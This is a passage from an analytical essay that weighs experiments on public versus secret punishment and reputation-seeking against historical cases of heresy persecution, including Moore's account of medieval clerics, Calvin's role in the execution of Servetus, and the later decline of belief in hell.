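Kurzban and colleagues contrast their results with a 1995 experiment by the economists Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, whose participants could punish someone for treating them unfairly. Secrecy made little difference to those participants. People seem to want revenge for their own injuries whether or not anyone is watching, but an audience seems to matter more when the injury is somebody else's. The persecution of heretics could fit either pattern, depending on what the persecutors believed. A man who thought a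 heretic was leading his children to hell would have seen himself as injured, while a man who had only heard of a heretic in the next town would have been more like Kurzban's students.

### What punishers gain

If people punish partly to make a good impression, punishing should make others think better of them. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A participant could first pay to punish someone who had refused to share money. A stranger who knew what the participant had done then decided how much money to send the participant. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the participant chose how much to give back.

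Among 397 such pairs, strangers sent 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to people who had not punished. Their trust was justified, because punishers also gave back 8 percentage points more. This is a problem for the pretence view, because if most punishers had been selfish people imitating good ones, they would not have been more trustworthy than everyone else. But the experiment measured only honesty with money, and people who are honest with money can still exaggerate their anger.

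Jordan and colleagues then let other participants share their own money as well as punish. Sharing won much more trust than punishing did. Strangers sent sharers 37 points more than non-sharers, but sent punishers only 4 points more than non-punishers. The offence was the same, but only 30 per cent of people now punished it, compared with 41 per cent of those who could punish but not share. So punishment fell by about a quarter once people had a better way to show their character. About four in five people shared whether or not they could also punish.

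Helping the victim may also win more respect than punishing the offender. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, ran 24 studies with 21,296 people. Participants saw people who compensated victims as better partners than people who punished offenders, and even punitive participants preferred the compensators. Someone who cares only about his reputation should therefore help victims when he can. But heresy has no obvious victim to compensate, so a villager who wanted to prove his devotion would have had fewer gentle ways to do it.

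### Anger that nobody can see

Jordan and Rand ran seven online experiments with 8,440 people to test the idea behind their office worker example, that people are angrier when they have had no chance to show generosity. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their outrage at someone who had 30 cents and kept all of it when he could have given half to another person. Nobody else in the experiments could identify them or meet them later. Some participants also had the chance to share 30 cents of their own with somebody else.

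Those who could share reported an average outrage of 30, and those who could not reported 35. In four experiments with 6,076 people, one of which had also measured outrage, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 from the selfish person. Of those who could not share, 32 per cent paid, compared with 27 per cent of those who could. Both differences are small. Individual outrage ratings typically lay about 30 points from the average, so a 5-point shift is easy to detect among thousands of people but impossible to notice in one person.

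Jordan and Rand tested the rival explanation that only people who refuse to share go easy on the offender. They gave 2,056 participants in one of the experiments a new chance to share about two weeks later, which showed roughly who would have shared earlier if they could. The earlier chance to share had reduced anger among both generous and selfish people, but more among the selfish. Hypocrisy or sympathy therefore probably explains some of the effect, but not all of it.

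Another possibility is that participants wrongly believed someone could reward or punish them. In one experiment, only 58 per cent correctly said that no other player could affect their pay. Jordan and Rand suspected that the question had suggested the idea to people, and when they worded it more neutrally in another experiment, 83 per cent answered correctly. In both experiments, the effect remained among those who answered correctly.

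If people act out of habit as though their reputation were at stake, those who think least about their decisions should show the effect most. The chance to share did influence secret punishment more among people who were less inclined to think their decisions through. When a later partner would learn what participants had done, careful thinkers responded to this as much as the others did. These results fit the formation view well, because they mean a concern for reputation can affect what people do even when their reputation is not at stake.

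Other results from these experiments support the sincerity view. Participants who shared their own money were much angrier at the selfish person than participants who kept it, with average ratings of 38 and 13. They were also more likely to pay to punish him. Across the experiments that offered both choices, including some with an audience, 36 per cent of sharers punished, compared with 10 per cent of those who had kept their money. Only about one in nine punishers had just kept their own money. Fear of looking like a hypocrite may have held some people back, but the simplest explanation is that people who cared about fairness acted on it in both decisions.

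### Punishment that its target never notices

A person who fines a cheat in secret may still hope to teach him a lesson. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed that motive too, by letting people pay to reduce an unfair player's earnings without the player ever learning that he had been punished. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid to do it.

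This is the closest laboratory counterpart to Konrad, the inquisitor who wanted heretics to suffer because they deserved it. Martin, who wanted only to protect people, would have kept his money. A milder interpretation is that participants disliked seeing a cheat end up rich and wanted to correct the result without wishing him any pain, but even then they wanted the correction for its own sake.

Crockett and colleagues also asked participants about their motives. People who said they wanted to deter bad behaviour tended to pay for punishments that could deter it, but how much people said they wanted retribution did not predict how much they spent on hidden punishment. If people today cannot reliably report a desire for retribution after a short game, an inquisitor's statement that he acted only out of love for souls is weak evidence about whether he also wanted heretics to suffer, even if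 he was sincere.

### Petitions with real targets

A fine of a few dollars is much milder than ruining someone's life. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) studied something closer to that by asking Americans whether they would sign real petitions on Change.org. Democrats read a petition to dismiss either the police chief of Los Angeles or a professor accused of making racist comments. Republicans read a petition asking Amazon to remove merchandise with the slogan "Blue Lives Murder". The four studies had 10,343 participants in total.

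Some participants knew that a supporter of their own party would learn whether they had signed, and would then decide how much of 50 cents to share with them. Others knew that the supporter would not learn whether they had signed. In one study the supporter only leaned towards the party, and in another the supporter was strongly committed to the party and its side of the dispute over policing.

| Participants and their audience | Signed when the audience would not know | Signed when the audience would know |
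|---|---|---|
| Democrats, weak supporter | 19% | 23% |
| Republicans, weak supporter | 22% | 27% |
| Democrats, strong supporter | 19% | 30% |
| Republicans, strong supporter | 15% | 25% |

The increases in front of weak supporters could be chance, but those in front of strong supporters are clear. In separate studies by Jordan and Kteily, audiences gave people who signed about 15 percentage points more of their money than they gave people who did not. Strong supporters gave signers 21 or 22 points more, and weak supporters only 12. The congregation kept raising its sentences because harshness won esteem, and in these studies too the most committed people rewarded harshness most.

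Participants could also read articles giving the other side before they signed. Audiences judged signers on more than zeal. They thought people who signed without reading much were more loyal to the cause, but also less fair and less competent. On average, they gave them less money than people who had read the articles first. Strong Republicans treated the two kinds of signer about equally, and no group of supporters preferred the people who had signed without reading.

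Participants seem to have expected this. When the audience would also learn whether they had looked at the other side, more of them opened the articles. Among Democrats facing a weak supporter, for example, the share rose from 35 to 52 per cent. Jordan and Kteily acknowledge that some may have opened the articles only for show. Even so, people competing for status can gain it through fairness as well as severity when their group admires fairness. Other Red Guards would probably have responded less favourably to a member who asked to hear her teacher's side first.

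### Punishing against one's own judgement

People who punish more in public may still agree with the punishment, so their behaviour is not necessarily false enforcement. Robb Willer and Michael Macy, who had helped simulate false enforcement on a grid, looked for it in the laboratory with Ko Kuwabara in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). Participants judged wines in one experiment and an academic text in another. Group pressure led people to give opinions they did not hold, and those who had given in then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed with the group. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic sincerely supported the norm, so false enforcement can convince others.

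These experiments show that false enforcement happens, which the simulation could not show. But criticising somebody's taste in wine hardly hurts anyone, so participants had no strong reason to refuse.

*Punitive but Discerning* (Jordan and Kteily, 2024) found something similar with more serious accusations, in eight studies of 15,472 Americans. According to its supplement, Democrats in some of the studies read about a biologist who faced allegations of misconduct, and Republicans read about a university dean who seemed to discriminate against men. Participants could donate 30 cents to a group trying to hold this person to account. Ten questions measured their own opinion, such as how likely the accusation was to be true and whether the group's approach was proportionate. Another person, who could share up to a dollar with them, either would or would not find out whether they had donated.

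Participants were more likely to punish when they had an audience from their own party, even when the case was doubtful and they questioned whether punishing was right. Jordan and Kteily describe this as reputation pushing people "away from their values". It is the clearest support for the pretence view in any of these experiments. But doubting a punishment is different from opposing it, and a 30-cent donation may feel harmless to someone who is undecided. The audience also increased punishment at least as much when guilt was clear, whereas we might expect people competing in zeal to be especially drawn to doubtful cases as a way to prove their loyalty.

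The most striking evidence from outside the laboratory that people hide their opinions comes from a study of a restriction rather than a punishment. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The great majority privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure, and these men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job and had an interview.

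This resembles the village where eight out of ten people secretly opposed the norm, except that here the researchers corrected the mistake, so nobody like Anna had to speak out first. It shows that a society can keep a norm that most of the people who could change it do not support. But nobody in the study had to hurt anyone to fit in, so it is not good evidence that most people who watched a heretic burn also privately opposed the burning.

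### Would people create hell?

The experiments concern offences that deserve a small fine or at most the loss of a job. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that comes closer to the original question about endless torment. David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues asked people online in six countries about creating hell and about a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Respondents counted as consistent only if they chose at least 5 on a seven-point scale of agreement, "Forever" from eleven durations, and at least 1 per cent as the share of humanity that deserves such pain.

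| Statement | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion does not explain the pattern in any simple way. The researchers describe the United Kingdom and China as mostly atheist or agnostic, yet they are in different columns. So are Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which are both mostly Muslim. This counts against the idea that people want endless punishment only because their faith teaches that God has arranged it.

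Sadism had a correlation of 0.25 with wanting to create hell, so it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and enjoyment of cruelty probably does not explain most of the support. Several questions about ideological fanaticism correlated slightly more strongly with wanting to create hell, between 0.26 and 0.37, but these correlations do not show whether fanaticism makes people want endless punishment or the other way round.

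### The dispute about careless answers

A survey table seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Wei Dai found this so implausible that he suspected someone had mixed up the results or many people had answered at random.

One of the survey's researchers replied that the table covered all 2,980 people, including those whose answers the researchers did not trust. The main analysis left out people who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible year of birth, or gave percentages that badly failed to add up. Among those who remained, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 10 per cent of humanity deserved such pain. Dai accepted the correction but argued that if careless answers had distorted the unfiltered Chinese figures so much, more of them had probably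 passed the filter in China than in the United States or Britain. That would make the difference between countries less reliable.

A member of the team replied that random clicking would rarely produce a consistent set of answers. Someone who clicks at random has a three in seven chance of choosing 5, 6 or 7 on the first question, a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever", and a near certainty of putting the percentage at 1 or more. If every respondent had clicked at random, about 4 per cent would have given all three answers and been counted as in favour of creating hell, well below the 11 to 25 per cent the survey found.

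Careless people do not always click at random. Someone who hurries through a survey by always choosing the last option would strongly agree, choose "Forever", say that all of humanity deserves it, and count as consistent. The team also reported, as reassurance, that the results barely changed when they included everyone. This shows that the result does not depend on the choice of filter, but it also means that the people the filter removed gave consistent answers about as often as the people it kept. Either most of the people it removed were paying attention to these questions, or carelessness can produce the same answers as conviction.

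The researchers list further reasons for caution. Their questions were abstract, and people's answers to such questions are often unreliable and may not reflect what they would do. Many respondents contradicted themselves. The translations may differ in meaning, and people who answer online surveys for money are not representative of their countries' populations. The figures are therefore better evidence that some people privately endorse endless punishment than of how many do.

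### How much punishment the audience explains

The experiments give a rough estimate of how much public punishment is for show. If an audience makes some people punish and deters no one, then of every 67 students in Kurzban's experiment who would punish in front of the room, 42 would also have done so in secret, and the other 25 (37 per cent) would punish only because of the audience. For people who signed a petition in front of a strong supporter, the same calculation gives 37 per cent for Democrats and 40 per cent for Republicans. In front of a weak supporter, it gives less than 20 per cent for either party.

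On these figures, most people who punish in public would also punish in private, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the pretence view, in which people stop once nobody can find out. The amounts of money fit the view better. Students spent only a third as much in secret as in front of the room, so the audience explains about two thirds of the total severity. Pretence may explain how far people go better than it explains which side they take.

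The remaining punishment may still reflect concern for status. Students who used the envelopes knew that researchers would study the results. Jordan and Rand's participants said afterwards that they had cared somewhat more about seeing themselves as good than about how they looked to others, which Storr would call playing to an imaginary audience. The 5-point drop in outrage when people could share also doesn't measure the full influence of reputation. The chance to share gave people a better way to look good, but it may not have removed every reason to look good by being angry.

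The evidence is much less useful for choosing between the formation and sincerity views. That would take something like the ten-year comparison of two congregations, and none of these experiments lasted nearly that long. The experiments do show that sincere anger and sensitivity to reputation can exist in the same person, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

In the survey, a minority also endorsed endless punishment even with no audience to impress. The figures for the United States, Britain and Pakistan are not far from the earlier example of a village with ten zealots among a hundred people. If medieval villages were similar, most people who repeated that heretics deserved endless torment would not have wanted it enough to create it themselves. But on the formation view, we should not expect them to be similar, because more people may have come to want it after growing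 up hearing such sermons every week.

### From small fines to burnings

The small sums are less of a problem than they seem. Jordan and Kteily cite research in which online games played for small amounts gave much the same results as in-person games played for ten times as much. If satisfying her wish to punish is worth $1 to a student and the approval of others in the room is worth $2, multiplying all the amounts by a thousand would not change her decision.

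Real persecution would strengthen the motives at work in the laboratory by different amounts. At a struggle session, the crowd's approval could decide whether a student kept her friends, her future and perhaps her safety. That might be worth thousands of times as much as the approval of fifteen strangers, which would make pretence far more common than in the laboratory. But beating a teacher also means overcoming much more pity than taking three dollars from a cheat, which would discourage students who had no real conviction. A student's conviction might also be much stronger if she believed that class enemies were about to destroy everything she cared about. Nobody knows how these three changes compare, so nobody can apply the figure of 37 per cent to a crowd in Beijing.

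The offences also differ. Almost everyone dislikes people who cheat a partner out of money, but only people who accept a particular doctrine object to denying the Trinity. An experiment on cheating may therefore overestimate private support for punishing heresy, or underestimate it among people who think heresy is far worse than theft. To find out how many inquisitors and Red Guards would have acted without an audience, historians have to look for people who wrote in private, gave up something they valued, or kept condemning after the crowd had turned against them.

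## The persecution of heretics and the doctrine of hell

Few inquisitors left diaries, so historians have found it easier to study who gained from persecution than what the persecutors privately felt. According to "The War on Heresy" (2012), a review in *America* of a book by the medievalist R. I. Moore, twentieth-century scholars had two main explanations for why medieval rulers and bishops began to hunt heretics. Either the authorities shared an old popular urge to stamp out anyone who was different, or they thought that only orderly courts could stop mobs from punishing heretics themselves. Moore starts with the ambitions of officials instead of the popular hatred that both earlier explanations start with.

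### Moore's case that persecution served a new governing class

Moore argued in *The Formation of a Persecuting Society* (1987) that the persecution of heretics, Jews, lepers and others grew in the eleventh and twelfth centuries because it helped a rising class of educated clerics gain and keep power. Arnold notes in *Persecution and Power in Medieval Europe* (2018) that readers often take the book for an attack on the medieval church, although Moore wrote mainly about clerics who worked at courts and in government.

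Much of Moore's argument rests on timing. Moore (2004), in *The war against heresy in medieval Europe*, reports that no contemporary recorded a single accusation of heresy in the tenth century. In the 1020s a bishop of Cambrai who discovered a group of unorthodox gospel readers let them go after a sermon and a confession. Accusations tended to come from people who were trying to win a quarrel. In 1016 the duke of Aquitaine told the canons of Poitiers cathedral that they would be guilty of the Arian heresy, an ancient error about the Trinity, if they did not support their bishop's reforms. He wanted them to give up either their posts or their wives, a demand unrelated to the Trinity. Moore thinks the victims at Orléans in 1022 died because of feuds left over from the royal family's seizure of the throne.

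His most detailed example is the alarm about Toulouse. Henry II of England tried to take the city in 1159, but Louis VII of France stood in the way, and Henry could not attack Louis because he was Henry's feudal lord. A plausible accusation that Louis or the count of Toulouse was protecting heretics would remove this obstacle. In 1163 a church council met at Tours, Henry's favourite city, under a pope who badly needed Henry's support. It announced that heresy was spreading from Toulouse like a cancer, although no surviving source had reported anything alarming there since 1145. For the next fifteen years, all the evidence of heresy in the region comes directly or indirectly from chroniclers in Henry's lands, while writers who lived much nearer noticed nothing unusual. The accusations continued after Henry's death, and in 1209 crusaders sacked Béziers and Carcassonne.

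Some clerics who took part had successful careers. John "of the Beautiful Hands" began in the household of the archbishop of Canterbury and became bishop of Poitiers in 1162. He attended the council at Tours, joined a mission against heresy in Toulouse in 1178, and became archbishop of Lyons in 1181. There he withdrew his predecessor's protection from Valdès, a preacher of poverty whose followers, the Waldensians, became some of the most hunted heretics in Europe. Moore argues that men like John, who had risen through education rather than family, needed enemies to unite them and to persuade everyone else to obey.

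Moore does not think they were simply pretending. "We persuade others most effectively when we have first persuaded ourselves", he says, which is also the reasoning behind *The Elephant in the Brain*. Part of his account fits the formation view better. Leading churchmen raised the alarm about popular heresy around 1140, and the authorities were pursuing heretics vigorously by the 1160s and had a full set of laws against them by the 1180s. Moore suggests, cautiously, that these gaps of about twenty years are the time students took to reach high office. If so, the men who wrote the laws had grown up with a fear their teachers had spread.

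We can't infer John's motives from his promotions, since a sincere enemy of heresy would have been promoted too. The timing of the persecution is more informative. Tenth-century clergy believed in hell as firmly as later clergy did, so the belief alone did not make people hunt heretics. But it might have led to persecution once there were heretics to persecute, and historians disagree about how many there were.

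### Biller's objections

The medievalist Peter Biller reviewed Moore's later book, *The War on Heresy*, for *Reviews in History*, which also printed Moore's reply. Biller objects mainly to Moore's treatment of the Cathars, whom historians have usually described as an organised church in southern France that believed in two gods, one good and one evil. Moore argues that churchmen largely imagined this organisation and its theology, at least for the twelfth century. Biller accuses him of relying on scholars who left out inconvenient evidence. For example, Moore wrote that nothing connected the theologian Alan of Lille, who described these heretics, with the region where they lived, but Alan dedicated his book to the count of Montpellier and, in another work, explained a Latin word with its local equivalent. Moore admitted that he had not known of the study that collected this evidence and had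 too lightly dismissed the possibility that Alan knew the region.

Biller also describes what people confessed to the inquisitor Peter Sellan. William of Caveroque had Waldensians in his workshop and argued with Franciscan friars about whether a man should kill. Two brothers put up three heretics for a night and hosted a debate, lasting almost all day, between the heretics and the local priest. Biller complains that Moore denies what such people believed, although some of them chose to die for it.

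Moore replies that he doesn't doubt that the heretics existed or that they died. He is examining what their persecutors thought they believed, and he says churchmen got this wrong, usually in good faith, though they sometimes deliberately made things up.

We can't tell from either historian's account whether the persecutors were sincere. If Biller is right, the inquisitors faced real opponents who, on Augustine's premises, were leading their neighbours to hell. They often misunderstood whom they were facing if Moore is right, but Martin, the inquisitor who wanted only to protect souls, could have made the same mistake. Only the deliberate inventions support the view that the persecutors were pretending, and they are better evidence about the people who planned the campaigns than about the friars who later ran the courts.

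Those friars executed fewer people than their reputation suggests. Bernard Gui, inquisitor of Toulouse from 1308 to 1323, recorded 630 cases, of which 41 (6.5 per cent) ended in a death sentence. Commonweal's review of Moore's book also contrasts churchmen's widespread fear of heresy with how seldom they punished anyone for it. Gui's other penalties, which included prison and confiscation, still ruined families. But an inquisitor who wanted to save souls would rather convert heretics than kill them, and one who was competing to look severe could have burned more people.

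Inquisitors also underwent some of the treatment they gave others. Most of them were Dominicans, who practised ritual flogging at their nightly prayers and had prisons in their own houses for friars who committed grave sins. This suggests they believed pain was good for the soul, although their austerity also won them admiration. Jacques Fournier, a bishop in the Pyrenees who later became pope, spent weeks arguing about the Trinity and the Messiah with a Jewish man named Baruch, whom a mob had forced to accept baptism. Fournier could have just threatened him, so he probably wanted Baruch to believe as well as to obey.

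### Doubters in the villages

The inquisitors' records contain some private opinions of people who would otherwise have left no trace. Arnold's *Sharp edge of the church's sword* mentions the free-thinkers who sometimes appear in them. Fournier questioned several between 1318 and 1325. Guillemette Benet, a peasant woman, concluded that the soul dies with the body because she had watched people die and seen only breath leave their mouths. Raimond de l'Aire, from a nearby village, thought the soul was only blood. If they were right, nobody could suffer after death.

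Frightened people may tell a judge what he wants to hear. Moore quotes the historian James Given, who argues that inquisitors could use interrogation to make their own fantasies seem real. But Fournier is unlikely to have suggested Guillemette's reasoning to her, because he was looking for Cathars and Waldensians, and it belonged to neither group.

These doubters show that not everyone agreed about hell, even in villages where everyone was supposed to go to church. They can't show how common doubt was, because we hear only of people whose neighbours reported them. Someone could also doubt hell and still want heretics punished. William's argument with the Franciscans comes closer to opposing that punishment, and crowds behaved differently from one case to another. In Cologne in 1163, onlookers pitied a girl who was burned with a group of heretics. At Saint-Gilles, according to the only surviving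 account, angry townspeople threw the preacher Peter of Bruys onto a bonfire that his followers had made out of crosses.

### Churches that competed by trying witches

Moore's evidence concerns particular rulers and clerics. In *Witch Trials*, the economists Leeson and Russ (2017) looked for a general connection between competition and persecution. Between about 1520 and 1700, European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Leeson and Russ argue that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for members and prosecuted witches to advertise their power to protect people from the devil. Where one church had no serious rivals, as in Spain and Italy, it had little need to advertise and could use force against heretics instead.

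They collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. Nobody knows how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured religious competition by counting battles in Europe's wars of religion, 424 in all. Comparing countries decade by decade, they found that each additional battle went with about 8 per cent more people on trial. That figure fell to about 3 per cent when they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of Europe at once. At the lower rate, a decade with ten more battles would have about 36 per cent more people on trial.

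Leeson and Russ found that battles one or two decades later did not predict witch trials as well as current battles did. This is some evidence that battles didn't just happen to occur in times and places that were already hunting witches. Bad weather, which other researchers had blamed for the trials, had no clear effect.

Still, the totals for individual countries do not match the theory closely.

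| Country | Battles | People tried for witchcraft | People tried per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 104 | 16,474 | 1,373 |
| England | 65 | 1,197 | 326 |
| France | 64 | 4,159 | 225 |
| Netherlands | 54 | 369 | 246 |
| Scotland | 32 | 3,563 | 5,090 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 9,796 | 9,796 |

Switzerland had four battles and by far the most trials for its population, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and few trials. Battles may be a poor measure of competition, since churches can compete fiercely without going to war. But the more loosely we measure competition, the less we can learn from the results about why anyone prosecuted witches.

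Later researchers used the same trial records to study 553 cities in Central Europe. They found that cities were more likely to hold their first witch trial after a decade with many religious battles, but less likely if those battles had been nearby, where competition should have been fiercest. Cities also tended to hold their first trial after their neighbours had, and after printers had issued new editions of *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters. As the number of editions in the previous ten years rose from about one to about three, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30 per cent. This suggests that magistrates acted partly on what they had read and what they saw other cities doing.

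The advertising theory also depends on sincere belief. A church could win members by burning witches only if ordinary people were afraid of witches. In 1258 the pope had to restrain prosecutions that people were demanding. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to try more witches because nearby Catholic cities were doing so. They may have wanted to look as zealous as the Catholics, or the trials may have convinced them that witches were everywhere.

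Witches were also not heretics. They usually belonged, at least formally, to the same church as their prosecutors, so they were not its rivals. Leeson and Russ argue that churches killed heretics mostly where they faced so little competition that no one could stop them. Their results therefore support the idea that rivalry can make authorities harsher but do not explain the burning of heretics.

### People who died for doctrine and approved of burning others

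The historian Brad Gregory, in *Salvation at Stake*, studied the roughly 5,000 people whom authorities executed for their religion in sixteenth-century western Europe. He argues that historians should take seriously the reasons that killers and victims gave, rather than treat religion as a disguise for something else. Many of the victims could have lived if they had recanted, and clergymen often spent weeks trying to persuade them. The authorities preferred a recantation to an execution, which might create a martyr.

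Recanting did not always save people. In the Netherlands, the laws of Charles V prescribed beheading for men who gave up their heresy and burning for those who did not. Many Protestants in Catholic countries avoided the choice between recanting and death by going to mass and keeping their beliefs to themselves. John Calvin, the reformer who led the church in Geneva, attacked them in print as cowards. So public religion in the sixteenth century involved much preference falsification, though some people were willing to die rather than take part in it.

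Thomas Cranmer, the archbishop of Canterbury who had made England's church Protestant, signed several recantations under the Catholic queen Mary, but she decided to burn him anyway. On the day of his execution in 1556, he was supposed to recant again in public. Instead he withdrew his recantations, and at the stake he put the hand that had signed them into the fire first. Kuran's theory explains this well, because Cranmer said what he thought once lying could no longer save his life.

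The case of John Philpot, an English clergyman whom Mary's officials burned in 1555, is more useful than martyrdom alone, which does not show that a man wanted anyone else to suffer. According to the Protestant historian John Foxe, Philpot told his examiners that Joan Bocher, whom a Protestant government had burned five years earlier for denying that Christ took flesh from his mother, was "well worthy to be burnt". He had an incentive to say so, because he did not want to be confused with radicals like her. But he was a prisoner facing the same death and could easily have argued that nobody should burn for doctrine, so it is difficult to believe that he was only pretending to think heretics should burn.

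### Michael Servetus in Geneva

Michael Servetus was a Spanish doctor who published his first attack on the doctrine of the Trinity in 1531 and later lived in France under a false name. In the 1540s he began writing to Calvin and sent him part of a new book. In February 1546 Calvin told his friend and fellow reformer Guillaume Farel that if Servetus came to Geneva, he would "never permit him to depart alive", provided his authority counted for anything.

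Servetus had the book printed secretly at Vienne in early 1553. A friend of Calvin's in Geneva exposed Servetus in letters to a Catholic cousin. Calvin supplied letters he had received from Servetus, and the Catholic authorities used them as evidence. Servetus escaped from prison, so they burned a picture of him instead. In August he turned up in Geneva, where someone recognised him in church. Calvin had him arrested and drew up the charges. The city's council condemned him, and he died at the stake on 27 October.

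Calvin had much to gain from the trial. Opponents led by Ami Perrin had taken control of the council that year and were disputing the ministers' right to exclude people from communion. In July Calvin offered to resign, and in September, while Servetus was in prison, he preached a sermon that he thought might be his last in Geneva. Defeating a notorious heretic would show the city that it needed him. This favours an explanation based on status and power, although Calvin's supporters did not win control of the council until 1555, when the votes of French refugees helped them considerably.

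The letter of 1546 counts against the idea that Calvin only took up the cause in 1553 to save his position, since it shows that he had privately wanted Servetus dead seven years earlier. It is weaker evidence of his motive. Calvin was already defending his authority in 1546, when the council had just jailed a maker of playing cards for insulting him, and he may have wanted to impress Farel, who admired severity. Servetus had also sent back a copy of Calvin's best-known book with scornful notes in the margins, and personal dislike could have produced the same letter without any concern for doctrine or status.

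Calvin's help to the Catholics at Vienne resembles one of the tests described earlier, in which Lotte can have the heretic punished only if nobody learns that she helped. Protestants would hardly have admired him for assisting an inquisitor, and he later denied being behind the arrest. So he seems to have wanted the punishment itself. But his friend wrote that it had taken much effort to get the letters out of him, which weakens the evidence.

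In Geneva, Calvin asked the council to behead Servetus rather than burn him, because beheading was less painful. Farel had already scolded him in a letter for wanting to be lenient, and the council refused. A man competing to look harsh would not have made this request. The request also suggests that Calvin did not want Servetus's suffering for its own sake, at least on earth. Yet in his 1554 defence of the execution, he argued that rulers must put God's honour before ordinary human feeling. He therefore had something in common with both Martin and Konrad.

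The judges' votes are easier to explain by concern for reputation. Many of the judges disliked Calvin, and Perrin tried to move the case to a larger council. But Catholics had already condemned Servetus, and so did the churches of Zurich, Bern, Basel and Schaffhausen when the council consulted them. If Geneva had let him go, it would have looked softer on heresy than the Catholics. According to Calvin, the final vote was unanimous. Some members may have agreed completely, and others may have kept their doubts to themselves, as the pretence view predicts.

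Servetus was sincere to the end. At the stake he called on Jesus as "Son of the eternal God". Farel had urged him to call Jesus the eternal Son of God, which would have meant accepting the Trinity, and Servetus refused.

Sebastian Castellio, a scholar in Basel, protested within months. He published, under a false name, a collection of writings against the persecution of heretics that included passages by Calvin himself. He observed that people call those they disagree with heretics. A man who is orthodox in one city is a heretic in the next, he wrote, so a traveller who wants to stay alive must change his religion as often as his money. In a second book he answered Calvin's defence, writing that to kill a man "is not to defend a doctrine, but to kill a man". He held that Calvin should have answered Servetus's arguments with arguments of his own.

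Castellio had a grievance against Calvin, because he had left a teaching post in Geneva after they fell out over doctrine. But he was poor, and his protest put him in danger. His second book was not printed until 1612, almost fifty years after he died. His case partly supports the pretence view, because it shows that some people kept quiet about their opposition to burning heretics. It also shows that a devout Christian of the time could condemn the execution using ideas that Calvin shared, so Calvin's belief in hell and reverence for the Bible did not force him to want Servetus dead.

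### Preaching a hell one does not believe in

Some clergymen hid their opinions for a reason that none of the three views covers. In *The Decline of Hell* (1964), the historian D. P. Walker studied seventeenth-century writers who doubted that the damned suffer forever. Many of them published anonymously or not at all. They feared for themselves, but they also feared what other people might do, because almost everyone assumed that without the fear of hell, ordinary people would rob and murder freely.

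Thomas Burnet, an English clergyman known for his theory of how the earth was formed, argued in a Latin treatise that a good God would not torment anyone endlessly. Yet he advised his readers to keep using the traditional doctrine when they spoke to the people, whatever they believed privately. He condemned in advance anyone who translated the passage into a common language, but translators had put it into English by 1730.

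Burnet recommended pretence as a deterrent, not as a way to gain status. He thought the threat of hell made people behave better, whether or not it was true. He also knew that candour could harm his career, because he had lost a post at court after an earlier book treated parts of Genesis as allegory. But he did not publish this treatise in his lifetime, and concern for his own safety cannot explain why he wanted other clergymen to keep the secret.

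This makes sermons poor evidence of what preachers valued. A historian who read only Burnet's public statements of the usual doctrine might conclude that he thought sinners deserved endless pain, though he found the idea appalling. Dai would be right that Burnet's expressed view differed from his values, but a status game would not explain the difference.

The policy was also hard to keep up. In 1690 John Tillotson, soon to be archbishop of Canterbury, preached before the queen that God has the right to punish sinners forever but is not obliged to carry out his threats. Critics complained that the threat would not frighten people who had heard it might be empty. When clergymen did keep their doubts to themselves, their congregations had no reason to suspect them. A clergyman who did not believe in endless torment could teach it because he thought it would do children good, and the children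 could grow up sincerely believing it.

### The burnings ended before belief in hell declined

English authorities last burned heretics in 1612, and Parliament abolished the penalty in 1677. Walker's doubters were still a small minority then. When Jonathan Edwards preached in Massachusetts in 1734 that sinners deserve infinite punishment, nobody there had hanged a dissenter for more than seventy years. So people stopped killing heretics while most still believed heretics would go to hell.

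They may have stopped believing that force could save anyone. John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that punishment can make people profess a belief but not hold it, which contradicts Augustine's third premise. Locke also doubted that persecutors acted out of love for souls. He said he would believe it when he saw them punish their own friends just as severely for adultery and fraud. Calvin would have met this standard fairly well. His church court pursued adultery, gambling and dancing among Geneva's leading families, which was one reason he had so many enemies.

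Incentives changed as well. After more than a century of religious wars, neither side could expect to destroy the other, and a ruler who expelled dissenters lost taxpayers and skilled workers to his neighbours. In 1648 the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of most German territories. Leeson and Russ point out that witch trials fell sharply around the same time, as their theory predicts. But arguments for toleration were spreading in the same decades, so we cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the change was due to incentives and how much to these arguments.

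Belief in hell declined much later and more slowly. In 1853 King's College London dismissed the theologian F. D. Maurice for questioning whether punishment after death lasts forever. Eleven years later, Britain's highest church court ruled that an Anglican clergyman could hope that God would eventually pardon the wicked. Nearly 11,000 clergymen responded by signing a declaration that the punishment of the wicked is everlasting. If most clergymen had only been pretending to believe this, many should have welcomed the ruling. Some may have signed because their colleagues did, but the doctrine faded from Anglican preaching over generations, as we would expect if most people had really held it. It has faded much less in the United States, where Gallup found in 2023 that 59 per cent of adults believed in hell.

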